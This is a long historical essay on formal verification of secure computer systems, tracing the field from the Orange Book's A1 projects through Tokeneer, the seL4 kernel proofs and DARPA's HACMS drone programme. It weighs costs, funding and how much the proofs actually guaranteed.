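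Boyer and Moore were right that an A1 certificate did not rule out coding errors like the one in the 64-byte routine. Neumann addressed the more practical question of where the few available specialists could do the most good. His answer holds only if they work early enough to change the design.

Proofs often came too late to guide a system's design. On Autodin II and similar projects, the System Development Corporation first asked its programmers to write formal specifications, but they treated these like code and could not understand them. It then gave the task to mathematicians, who worked apart from the programmers. Clark Weissman recalled that the specification and the code "were in a race to finish, and code won". The mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the finished program.

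### The systems that aimed for A1

SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor) began as part of Project Guardian and in 1985 became the first system to earn an A1 rating. The proof tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so people had to do much tedious analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even.

When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3. Honeywell stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. This very low estimate came from one company's marketing department, but it is the closest thing in this history to a commercial valuation of design proof.

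Blacker was a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, the Defense Department's computer network. The System Development Corporation began developing it in 1984 and tried to correct the company's earlier mistakes. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the verification team check the design documents and later the code. The verifiers spent many hours on this and found problems early. They wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right amount of detail. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

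The proof did not cover Blacker's communications security functions, which included encryption. The developers had considered including them, but they knew of no one who had put a formal specification of encryption equipment into practice, and they judged a combined proof to be beyond the state of the art. They also had to satisfy both of the NSA's cultures. They kept the formal specifications of the whole system unclassified so that more people could review them, but classified those of the individual devices. Weissman presented a paper on the project in 1988, then lost permission to release it and could not publish it until 1992.

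The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) made the most ambitious commercial attempt. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines and isolated them from one another except where it let them share data. The design preserved the standard interfaces of DEC's operating systems, so customers could keep using familiar programs.

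DEC began with a study in 1981–1982 and had a prototype running by 1984, but a full test with outside users did not start until late 1989. The kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. To guard against sabotage, the company kept the development machine off the company network and in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The formal specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long, but the team never completed it. Even so, the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and they called the test with users highly successful.

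DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990 without selling it. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that shipping it would have left DEC with an unprofitable product. The hardware it ran on had become slow and expensive beside newer VAX machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the local networking standard that customers wanted. The kernel was also a time-sharing system, and much of the world had moved to workstations. DEC could have fixed all this but did not believe that sales would repay the cost, though some of the developers thought there were enough potential users.

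Smith (2013) reports in *TCSEC* that the trusted part of LOCK, a secure system that Honeywell developed, took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 years of full-time work for one person. LOCK became the basis of a guard that passed email between networks with different levels of classification. The developers completed the proofs and passed their tests, but never finished the A1 evaluation. They had expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, since LOCK was the agency's project, but the NSA was not ready to do so. The NSA adopted the guard without a completed evaluation.

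Smith also compared the flaws that different teams found in the mail guard over 90 days. The ordinary testers found far more than the formal assurance team. He likened formal assurance to a drug-sniffing dog: "it finds what it looks for". His count covered flaws of every kind, while the proofs concerned only leaks between classification levels, so it reveals little about how well the proofs worked for that purpose, but it does show how much of a working system they didn't cover. Schell told Smith that LOCK's figures looked nothing like those he had seen on other A1 projects such as Blacker, and that its developers could not have followed the process correctly. Smith rejected this and says Schell had no documents to support it.

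### A shrinking market

Much of the delay came from the wording of the criteria. The people who wrote them had assumed they agreed on what the terms meant, but they often gave different answers when evaluators asked. The centre began to treat each ruling like a precedent in case law, and every ruling went through weeks, months or even years of proposals, comments and revisions. Meanwhile, a manufacturer choosing between two designs could get no reliable advice. Schaefer says the rulings always seemed to add requirements, which people in the field called "criteria creep".

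In one dispute that sounds absurd in hindsight, evaluators insisted that a computer's security software be isolated from everything else on the machine, even though the computer was used only for administration and allowed no outside users or programs. Lipner quotes an evaluator's definition of "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Manufacturers complained that young computer science graduates were judging much more experienced developers.

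IBM's RACF, the drafters' own model for C2, received only a C1. Lipner recalls that this was because it did not clear old data from reused storage, while Schaefer says it was because customers could switch off the security log. Schaefer adds that KVM, a candidate for A1, would have received a D, the lowest rating. Its design met the highest-level requirements, but its kernel could not track what individual users did inside a shared virtual machine, so it failed a lower-level one.

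By the time a highly rated product reached the market, ordinary products were usually cheaper and more up to date. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle. Government departments would request proposals with strong security requirements, then waive or weaken the requirements and buy the ordinary product. Low sales meant that manufacturers had to spread their costs over fewer machines and charge more for each, which put off more buyers. Fewer manufacturers then thought it worth entering an evaluation.

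When Multics was the only system rated B2, the Air Force tried to specify B2 or its equivalent for a purchase. The procurement officer refused because only one product could qualify, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other buyers specified ratings that were too high. At least one demanded A2, which did not exist, and many specified A1 for systems whose users were already cleared for almost everything on the machine. Schaefer thought B1 would have been enough for those systems.

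Schaefer recalled that the centre's staff could not persuade their own director, or most of the office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the approved list. The secure systems were hard to use, and rules such as "no write down" confused and frustrated new users.

Purchasing decisions did not follow the case for public money, which had rested on the claim that military missions could not tolerate failures a business might accept. That claim may have been true of the missions, but most of the researchers and officials who argued for provable systems did not have to buy them within a budget and a deadline, or work with them every day.

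In the late 1980s the centre settled for a lower standard and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, which needed no formal model and no proof. Manufacturers responded because their standard products could meet C2. Lipner's figures show 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, with 60 at C2 or B1 and only four at A1. A C2 rating could also mean rather little. Microsoft's Windows NT rating in 1996 applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled.

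### What endorsement did to the tools

To earn an A1 rating, a manufacturer had to use one of the three verification systems that the centre had endorsed: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology or the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. Endorsement gave the tools an official use but also brought two burdens.

The centre used a Multics computer for its own work, so developers had to spend considerable effort converting each endorsed tool to run on Multics. Walker complained that this happened just as the rest of the world was moving to stand-alone machines. Multicians, a website about the system's history, dates the cancellation of Multics to 1986, a year after its B2 rating. The centre's own machine stayed in service until 1998, so it could still run the converted tools, but few people elsewhere used Multics.

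Endorsement also brought the tools under export controls, so some theorem provers came to count as auxiliary military equipment. Walker had wanted an open programme, but he watched the agency exhaust the developers with conversions and then restrict who could see or use the results. He told NSA managers not to let their people get hold of such technologies "because they'll kill them", and compared the tools to oak trees that vines were slowly covering. Walker was not neutral, since he had fought the agency over this question and later founded a computer security company. But MacKenzie and Pottinger confirm that others who worked on the tools had doubts about the effects of official support.

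The government imposed the controls because it did not want other countries to examine its secure systems in detail for weaknesses. It also knew that foreign governments with secure computers would be harder to spy on.

The export restrictions on finished systems did the most visible commercial damage. The VAX developers described the controls on B3 and A1 operating systems as "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The market was too small to support these products, and foreign customers could have enlarged it, so the government was limiting demand for systems it was trying to encourage.

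### The property the sponsor wanted

The Orange Book's higher classes were about keeping secrets. They required labels for a hierarchy of clearances that banks did not have, and they covered reading far more thoroughly than alteration. The Bell–LaPadula model at their centre forbids a user without top-secret clearance to read a top-secret war plan, but lets him write to it, because that moves information upwards. Unless another permission prevents it, he can ruin the plan without being able to read it. The model therefore does not protect against a bank's main fear, which is that somebody will change the balances.

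MITRE had modelled integrity in the 1970s, but integrity never became as prominent as confidentiality. The criteria also did not explicitly require protection against attempts to make a system stop working, an omission that Schaefer and his colleagues had to defend at the Pentagon. Customers outside the military mostly wanted features like those in division C and accepted weaker evidence that the features worked. The emphasis on confidentiality did not suit every military user either. Lipner reports that a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with electronic messages.

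John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory raised a deeper objection in the 1980s. He described an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by reducing every user and file to the lowest security level and then granting the request.

Suppose System Z starts in a secure state, with no files open. Alice and the war plan are top secret, while Bob and the canteen menu are unclassified. Bob asks to read the war plan. System Z relabels everything as unclassified and lets him read it. Bob's level now equals the plan's, so he is not reading up. He can also copy the plan into the menu without writing down, because the two files now have the same level. The system started in a secure state and each change preserves the two rules, so it is secure according to the Basic Security Theorem, even though an uncleared user is reading the war plan.

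Defenders of the model could reply that the rules make sense only if labels stay fixed while the system runs, a condition known as tranquillity, which System Z violates at the first request. But real systems sometimes need to change labels. Officials declassify documents, and Ware's task force had already noticed that a calculation might produce a result more sensitive than its inputs. A model that allows some changes needs a rule for which ones are acceptable, and the theorem can't be used to choose that rule.

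MacKenzie and Pottinger treat the question of whether System Z refutes the model as still in dispute. System Z shows that the theorem could not justify the definition of security on which it rested, but it does not show that any actual kernel was insecure, since nobody would build such a machine. McLean worked for the Navy, so the criticism came from inside the Defense Department, which had made the model part of its standard.

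Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer at SRI had meanwhile proposed a better definition of security. They based it on whether one group's actions can change what another group sees, rather than on which files each user may read or write. If the first group's actions cannot do so, that group is "non-interfering" with the second.

Let *w* be any sequence of commands that Alice and Bob might give, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with Alice's commands deleted. The system satisfies noninterference if out(Bob, *w*) = out(Bob, *w*′) for every *w*, where out(Bob, *w*) is everything Bob sees when the system runs *w*. Bob must see exactly what he would have seen if Alice had given no commands.

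System Z fails this test. If Alice writes the war plan and Bob then reads it, he sees her text, but without her commands he would see an empty file. The test also detects the covert channel in which the Trojan horse signalled 1011 by holding the menu open. Without the commands from Alice's side, all of Bob's attempts to write would succeed and he would record 0000. Under the older approach, people had to search for covert channels separately after checking the access rules. Noninterference covers both with one condition, provided that the mathematical description of the system includes whatever carries the signal, such as the lock or the clock.

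Noninterference was a scientific gain, and agencies that cared about leaks had good reason to want it. LOCK was the first real system to use the definition. But noninterference can be stricter than people need. If Alice sends an encrypted message over a shared network, Bob may see that a message has passed even though he cannot read it, and the strict definition counts this as interference. C. T. Sennett of Britain's Defence Research Agency wrote in 1995 that the approach had worsened the conflict between security and usefulness. Noninterference also remained a theory of who can learn what, so it did not directly help a bank worried about its balances.

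### Two participants look back

Lipner concludes that, on the whole, the Orange Book did more harm than good. He judges that it failed if its aim was a rich supply of highly assured systems. He gives it more credit for raising ordinary standards, because most large manufacturers sought C2 ratings and the features that C2 required are now common, but he leaves open whether manufacturers would have added those features anyway. He thinks the criteria diverted researchers and manufacturers into "blind alleys", including mandatory security, formal models of it, and excessive documentation.

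Schaefer criticises the way the centre applied the criteria more than the criteria themselves. He believes manufacturers would not have built trusted systems without a published standard to aim at, and he still prefers Schell's ladder to the more flexible criteria that followed. In his view, slow, overcautious evaluation and a shortage of people with experience of building such systems drove manufacturers away.

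Both men had their own work to defend. Lipner had cancelled the VAX kernel, and a weak market makes that decision look wise. Schaefer had helped write the criteria, so he had reason to blame how they were administered rather than the criteria themselves. Their agreement that evaluation drove up costs and discouraged manufacturers is therefore more credible than either man's overall verdict. Neither account can show how much code proof would have achieved, because A1 never required it. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that even design proof was no more common in the mid-1990s than it had been ten years earlier.

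## 1995–2011: proof moves elsewhere and reaches the code of a kernel

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, replaced the Orange Book. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, began work on it with its European counterparts in 1993. In December 2000, people at a security conference held a wake for the old standard. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria*, observed that corporate America was ignoring the new standard much as it had ignored the old one. The NSA kept a role in certifying products, and its name appears beside NIST's on NIAP's *Delta Security Technologies Sentinel Model III Computer Security System* (2002), a report from the American evaluation scheme.

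### High assurance for small products

Unlike the Orange Book, the Common Criteria let people choose a product's functions and the strength of the evidence for them separately. A customer can write a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product, and a manufacturer writes a security target for its own product. Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade the strength of the evidence.

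The maker of an electronic lock whose only function is to open for a valid card could now claim that function and offer very strong evidence for it, without adding the classification labels that an A1 rating required. The drawback is that buyers can't tell from the level alone what a product does, so they also have to read the claims.

Smith writes that manufacturers submitted small devices for evaluation under the newer criteria, including smart cards and odometers for commercial shipping in Europe. He counted 200 to 300 Common Criteria evaluations a year from 2007. They clustered at EAL4, which he says some people consider barely tolerable, and very few went higher. Even EAL4 could cost $150,000 to $350,000 and take 9 to 25 months. Smith estimated that only 3 to 6 per cent of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been through any evaluation. The new standard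 made it easier to certify a small, thoroughly proved product, but few buyers seem to have demanded one.

### Tokeneer

After LOCK, the NSA commissioned one of the best-documented demonstrations of formal methods. Smith's view that the agency abandoned formal assurance after LOCK and turned to SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory access rules, is therefore too strong.

Tokeneer was an NSA research system for controlling entry to a secure room. A visitor presented a smart card and a fingerprint at the door, and the system recorded on the card what the visitor could do on the computers inside. The NSA asked Praxis, a British company, to rebuild the software that ran the door. According to The Engineer's *Praxis develops vault access system*, the NSA invited Praxis because of the company's secure software for Mondex, a business that later became part of Mastercard.

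*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes the work. Another contractor, SPRE, wrote a protection profile that gathered the security requirements into a small core. Praxis developed the core to the EAL5 standard and used ordinary good practice for the remaining software. It wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, and proved that the specification had the required security properties. The programmers then wrote the core in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that lets tools check for errors such as buffer overflows before the program runs.

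Three people working part-time finished in a year. They produced 9,939 lines of core code in 260 person-days, or 38 lines a day, including the time for requirements, design, proof and testing. SPRE simulated a year's use and found two failures within the project's scope, both omissions from the user manual. It concluded with 90 per cent confidence that the core's reliability exceeded 0.9999. That figure applies to specified patterns of use, so it is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

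Two of the paper's six authors worked for the NSA and two for Praxis, so both customer and supplier had an interest in a good result. All six were fairly open about the exercise's limits. The NSA had not paid for the full evaluation that the highest levels required, and the exercise could not show whether the method would work on very large systems. They remarked that researchers never had the budget to find out.

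In 2008 the NSA released the code and project documents. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, quoted in Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008), called them "unprecedented experimental material" for academic research. The agency, which had kept the Blacker paper from publication for four years, now gave outsiders a complete example to examine. Moy's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* describes how people later tried newer tools on it.

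The NSA was buying a method that other customers had already helped to develop. Barnes and colleagues say that Praxis had used it on commercial and government projects, and they cite accounts of a commercial secure system and an air traffic control information system. Microsoft was also developing tools, including SLAM, which automatically checked whether device drivers, the programs that operate hardware, used the operating system's interface correctly. These customers wanted fewer faults at a price they could justify, and they did not need a complete proof to get that.

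### Separation kernels

Defence users still had to keep secrets apart, and the separation kernel, an idea John Rushby published in 1981, offered a simpler way to do it. The kernel divides one computer into compartments that behave like separate machines and can communicate only through approved channels. It doesn't have to handle clearances or labels, so there is much less to prove about it than about a kernel that enforces the Bell–LaPadula rules on every file.

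A team that included John McLean, the inventor of System Z, verified and helped certify a device with a separation kernel of about 3,000 lines of code. In 2007 the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate issued a protection profile for such kernels. Green Hills Software proved a related property of its INTEGRITY kernel during an EAL6+ evaluation. Rockwell Collins, an electronics company, built separation into the AAMP7 processor, and David Hardin and colleagues proved that information could flow between its compartments only as intended.

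This work was useful to customers who needed isolation, but the proofs left gaps. McLean's team proved that the kernel kept data separate, not that it did everything correctly, and the team did not carry out a machine-checked proof directly on the C code. The AAMP7 proof went only as far as a detailed design close to the microcode, the processor's lowest layer of instructions, and people compared the design with the microcode by hand.

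### Three descriptions of one kernel

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the code of a more general kernel matched its design. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents what the team believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. Functional correctness means that the program always behaves as specified.

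seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest of the operating system to ordinary programs outside it. It lets programs run, communicate and use memory. A program must hold a capability, an unforgeable token of permission, to use almost anything. The kernel consists of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly.

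The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification adds how each operation works, including the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the program that runs. The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. A tool translated the prototype into the executable specification, and the team then rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast.

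The kernel's scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how the levels differ. Suppose a high-priority navigation program and a low-priority logging program are ready to run, while a camera program is waiting for data. The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick a ready program or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires the kernel to search from the highest priority downwards, so it must pick the navigation program. The C code implements that search with arrays and pointers.

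The proofs connecting these levels are called refinement proofs. Let *s* be a state of the lower-level description and σ a state of the higher-level one, and let *R*(*s*, σ) mean that the two states match. The team had to show that:

if *R*(*s*, σ) and the lower level can move from *s* to *s*′, then the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ such that *R*(*s*′, σ′).

If the two levels start in matching states, every later state of the lower level also matches a state of the higher one. The proof is by induction, as in the Basic Security Theorem, but here each step preserves agreement between two descriptions of the kernel.

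If a mistake in the C code made the camera program run, the proof would fail because neither specification allows it. If a mistake made logging run before navigation, the abstract specification would allow that order but the executable specification would not, so the proof connecting the executable specification to the C code would fail. The team proved this connection and the one between the two specifications, which together imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. That final theorem does not guarantee priorities, so someone who needs navigation to run first has to rely on the executable specification.

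Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. For example, the scheduler keeps programs in lists where, if one entry points forwards to another, the second must point back to the first. The team had to show that the scheduler preserved this property and that no other part of the kernel broke it. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of them connected. This is why even a small amount of kernel code takes a lot of work to verify.

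The team also changed the kernel to make proof easier. The kernel handles hardware interrupts only at a few chosen points, which reduced the possible orders of events the proof had to cover. The programmers avoided some common features of C. The people writing proofs could ask for changes before the design was settled, whereas on earlier projects such as Autodin II the code had got ahead of the specification.

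### What the proof covered

The proof shows that the kernel cannot crash, loop forever, or be subverted by malformed requests or buffer overflows. It assumes nothing about how user programs behave, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began in earnest. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to mean that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero instead. None of the defects in the C code came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already corrected many design mistakes while connecting the two specifications.

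All these guarantees depend on assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They relied on testing for the management of the processor's caches (its small, fast memories) and on informal argument for part of their treatment of the kernel's own memory. The proof applied only to a kernel running on one processor.

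Klein and colleagues conceded that their proof did not guarantee that the specification described what users expected, but pointed out that the specification was easier to reason about than the C code and a third of its size when both were written in the same notation. They had separately proved that a high-level model of the access controls was secure, but had not yet connected this model to the code.

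The 2009 result was therefore the reverse of an A1 rating. The team had proved that the code met its specification but had not yet proved that the specification was secure. The proof answered Boyer and Moore's objection to A1 but not Neumann's worry about faulty specifications, so a customer who wanted a strong guarantee needed both proofs.

### The cost of depth

The team estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, with roughly 9 spent on tools, libraries and other general work and 11 on proofs specific to seL4. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible for the kernel, gives about 25 person-years for everything, including design and programming. It lists 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 lines of script per line of C.

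At 250 working days a year, 20 person-years comes to 1.5 verified lines per person per day. Counting only the seL4-specific proofs raises the rate to 2.7. The team expected a similar kernel to take six person-years, or about five lines a day. The last two rates fall within the two to six lines a day that Young and McHugh had estimated for Gypsy in 1987. Two decades of progress had not obviously increased how many lines a specialist could verify in a day.

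Proofs had changed in how much they established about each line of code. Gypsy's designers had built the language for verification, and users proved the properties they chose to specify. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code met its whole specification, despite the pointers and shared data that make kernels hard to analyse. Tokeneer's rate of 38 lines a day reflects a shallower proof. Praxis proved selected properties, used tools to rule out common errors, and tested the system against the specification.

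The seL4 kernel was also fast enough to use. Klein and colleagues report that the simplifications behind the UCLA kernel had made it about ten times slower. In their tests, seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a message, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code. However, the seL4 figure came from an optimised routine they had not yet verified.

Claims that proof was cheaper than conventional certification need more caution. A NICTA (2009) slide presentation put verification at $6 million and EAL6 certification at $87 million. The larger figure assumes a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, which also appears in the 2009 paper. But the Trustworthy Systems page gives the same rule as $1,000 per line, which would lower the cost of certification to $8.7 million and the apparent saving from more than 90 per cent to about 30 per cent. Neither comparison includes the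 cost of officially evaluating the verified kernel.

Changing the kernel could also take a lot of work. A simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. But one change to how programs reply to messages took about a person-year to re-verify, even though it affected under 5 per cent of the code, because it broke assumptions elsewhere. Manufacturers who released new versions quickly would still have had reason to hesitate.

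### Who paid for the code proof

The acknowledgements in the 2009 paper list Australia's communications department and the Australian Research Council, which funded NICTA, but no US agency. This alone doesn't settle whether a US agency funded the work, because research centres often use a standard funding statement, but later grant reports give stronger evidence.

The Asian Office of Aerospace Research and Development, a US Air Force research office, gave the team a 12-month grant that paid for 0.6 of a full-time post. In their final report, *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, Andronick and Klein describe the code proof as earlier work. They attach a paper on it as background and say the grant did not directly fund that paper.

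The grant paid for research on a device that connected one terminal to several networks with different classifications, one at a time, without letting information pass between the networks. Most of the device's software was Linux, which has millions of lines of code. The designers isolated Linux so that the security of the running device depended only on seL4 and about 1,500 other lines. They proved the security property for a high-level model and left a proof for the complete working code for later. The Air Force had wanted since the 1970s to share one machine among several classification levels, and a verified kernel made that look more practical.

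A second grant ran from June 2010 to September 2012. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) reports that it partly supported proofs of integrity and confidentiality. The integrity proof showed that a program could change only what it had permission to change. This proof took less than one person-year because the team could work mainly with the abstract specification and carry the result down to the C code. The confidentiality proof covered about 98 per cent of the kernel. To finish it, the team had to modify the scheduler and interrupt handling.

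*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a completed proof of noninterference for seL4 configured as a separation kernel. It also describes an automatic proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The funding note again lists only Australian bodies, although the Air Force had helped to pay for some of the security proofs, so such notes are an incomplete record of who funded the work.

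CompCert, a verified compiler for C, dealt with the gap that Walker had left to testing in 1980. It translates a program into assembly code with a proof that the two are equivalent. Xavier Leroy developed it at INRIA, France's public research institute for computing, which suggests French public support, though the project may have had other sponsors. Fisher and colleagues used seL4 and CompCert as their leading examples when they explained why formal methods had become practical.

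### How much credit the agencies deserve

US security agencies therefore did not directly fund the breakthrough. It is partly true that their earlier spending supplied the methods, tools and trained people that made it possible, and the case is strongest for ideas.

Klein and colleagues say that their approach "mirrors the UCLA effort" in using refinement and aiming for functional correctness. ARPA had helped to fund that effort. Both the UCLA and seL4 teams found that invariants took most of the work. The later security proofs used noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer had developed at SRI. The seL4 work owed ideas to this earlier research, even though the UCLA team had finished only 20 per cent of its proofs by Klein and colleagues' count, a lower share than other accounts give.

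The case is weaker for tools. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that Lawrence Paulson in Cambridge and Tobias Nipkow and Markus Wenzel in Munich had developed. The kernel belonged to the L4 family, which Jochen Liedtke had begun in Germany. The verification of the AAMP7 drew more directly on the American line of tools. The verifiers used ACL2, a successor to the Boyer–Moore prover, and one of them, William Young, had helped produce the estimate for Gypsy.

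Fisher and colleagues also give several reasons that have little to do with security agencies, including faster processors, better automation and tools that people other than their inventors could use. Their example of automation is the SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. On the same computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. They call this an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 25. Such automation helped more with the later proof about the compiled program than with the original seL4 proof, which people guided by hand.

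A shortage of money also does not explain why the NSA had not reached a code proof earlier. The trusted part of LOCK took about 105 person-years and had only a proof of its design, while seL4, whose code was proved, took about 25 in all. The comparison is rough because the two systems differed in size, purpose and paperwork, but it suggests that better tools and a smaller target would have helped the NSA more in the LOCK years than a bigger budget.

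American spending in the 1970s and 1980s gave the seL4 team a close precedent and an important definition of security, so the agencies can reasonably claim to have helped define the problem. Researchers elsewhere might have supplied the precedent and the definition without that money, since Europe also had strong traditions in refinement and program proof, but nobody can say how much later. The code proof would probably have gone ahead much as it did without American money in the years just before 2009, because public funders elsewhere paid for it.

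Although the funding was civilian, the result was not open at first. Computerworld reported that NICTA would transfer its intellectual property to its spin-off Open Kernel Labs, whose software already ran on hundreds of millions of consumer devices. The team released seL4 as open-source software only in July 2014, nearly six years after the NSA published Tokeneer. By then the US military had become a much larger customer. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* says the group began work for DARPA's HACMS programme in August 2012, three years after the code proof.

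## 2012–2026: HACMS tests verified software against attackers

In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who plugged a device into the diagnostic socket under a car's steering wheel could replace the software on every computer in the car. Cars then had roughly 30 to 100 computers, which controlled the brakes among other things. A year later the two researchers did the same without touching the car. One of their four methods used a digital song that played normally on a PC but made the car's CD player write past the end of a block of memory, much like the faulty 64-byte routine.

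Military vehicles were becoming vulnerable in a similar way. According to DARPA, their makers had relied on keeping onboard computers off networks and on attackers not knowing how those computers worked. Both protections fail once a vehicle takes orders by radio and runs widely available software. In August 2012 DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could produce vehicles that resisted remote attack.

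The programme ran for four and a half years in three 18-month phases and ended with a demonstration in April 2017. Trustworthy Systems puts the budget for the aircraft work at $18 million. A separate team worked on ground vehicles, so the whole programme cost more.

Fisher and colleagues, who all managed HACMS at some point, write that they assumed an attacker who could not touch the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its design and source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could hit many vehicles at once over a wide area. To keep the programme manageable, they assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Unlike the NSA's communications security tradition, HACMS never depended on the enemy's ignorance.

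### An open quadcopter and a military helicopter

DARPA had the researchers work on pairs of vehicles. The aircraft team, led by Rockwell Collins, began with a hobbyist's quadcopter whose software was open source, so everyone in the programme could study and change it. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that could fly itself or carry pilots. Only people whose organisations already had ties to the helicopter could work on it. The researchers developed a method on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied it to the helicopter with some help.

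The team gradually made the quadcopter more like the helicopter. In the second phase they gave it two computers, as the helicopter had. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and controlled the motors, while the mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. A method that worked on the quadcopter then had a reasonable chance of working on the helicopter.

This arrangement also eased the conflict between secrecy and research that had delayed the Blacker paper. Outsiders could read the quadcopter's code and try the tools, though they could not inspect the helicopter.

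The ground team similarly paired a research robot with an Army truck for hauling heavy equipment. It focused on tools that would let people without expertise in formal methods combine proved and unproved software.

### Building from a model

The aircraft team first modeled the software in a language called AADL, listing the components, what data passed between them and when each one ran. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes how the team reasoned about this model using contracts, which stated what each component could assume about its surroundings and what it guaranteed in return.

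Suppose the team wants to show that the motors respond only to the legitimate ground station. The decryption component guarantees that it passes on only messages with a valid authentication code, and the flight component guarantees that it acts only on messages from the decryption component. If the model has no other route to the motors, the claim follows from the two guarantees. Roughly, if *A* is what the team assumes about the outside world, *G*₁ to *Gₙ* are the components' guarantees and *G* is the property wanted for the whole aircraft, a tool called AGREE tries to prove:

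*A* and *G*₁ and … and *Gₙ* together imply *G*.

If AGREE can't prove a property, it produces a scenario in which the property fails. On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check the rules for what each ground station may do, since a station allowed to steer the camera should not necessarily be able to change the route.

This is a design proof, which assumes that each component satisfies its contract. If the decryption component has a bug that lets forged messages through, its guarantee is false, and the conclusion about the motors no longer follows. Each component must therefore be verified separately. The method allows either proof or thorough testing for this, so a proof about the whole aircraft can depend on tests.

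The team wrote many of the components in Ivory, a programming language that the software company Galois created for the project. Ivory produces C code but leaves out the features of C that cause most memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, for example, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. An Ivory version of the 64-byte routine could not write outside its block, though it might still copy the wrong bytes.

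By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, some nine times as much as seL4. The team could write this much in 16 months because they mostly settled for weaker guarantees than the seL4 team, who had proved that their kernel did exactly what a full specification required. The quadcopter team proved that the software was free of memory errors, that it dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller.

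The mission computers of both aircraft eventually ran seL4, which kept the components apart. A tool called Trusted Build used the model to generate both the code connecting the components and the seL4 settings specifying which of them could communicate. Generating the connecting code from the model made it much harder for the two to diverge, as the code and specification had on Autodin II.

### An attacker who already controls the camera

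DARPA later demonstrated an attack on a quadcopter without these protections. The attackers exploited a flaw in its camera software and overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link. They then took control of the aircraft and flew it to their base.

On the HACMS quadcopter, the camera software ran on Linux inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An attacker who broke in and gained root access would have complete control of Linux. On an ordinary computer, he would then control the whole machine. On the quadcopter, Linux ran as a program on top of seL4, so root access gave him no authority over the seL4 kernel.

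The attacker first tries to overwrite the encryption keys. This fails because the keys are in another component's memory, and Linux does not hold the capability that seL4 requires for access to it. He then tries to send commands directly to the flight computer, but the link belongs to the trusted part of the system, and the team has given Linux no way to use it. He can still crash the camera software or send false pictures, which might mislead the operator. But he can't steer the aircraft, and the operator can restart the virtual machine from the ground.

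In 1972, Anderson's panel wanted a security kernel to provide this kind of containment. seL4's code was proved to enforce whatever permissions people gave it, but the proof did not cover whether they had chosen the right ones. If they had given Linux access to the keys, the kernel would have correctly let the attacker overwrite them.

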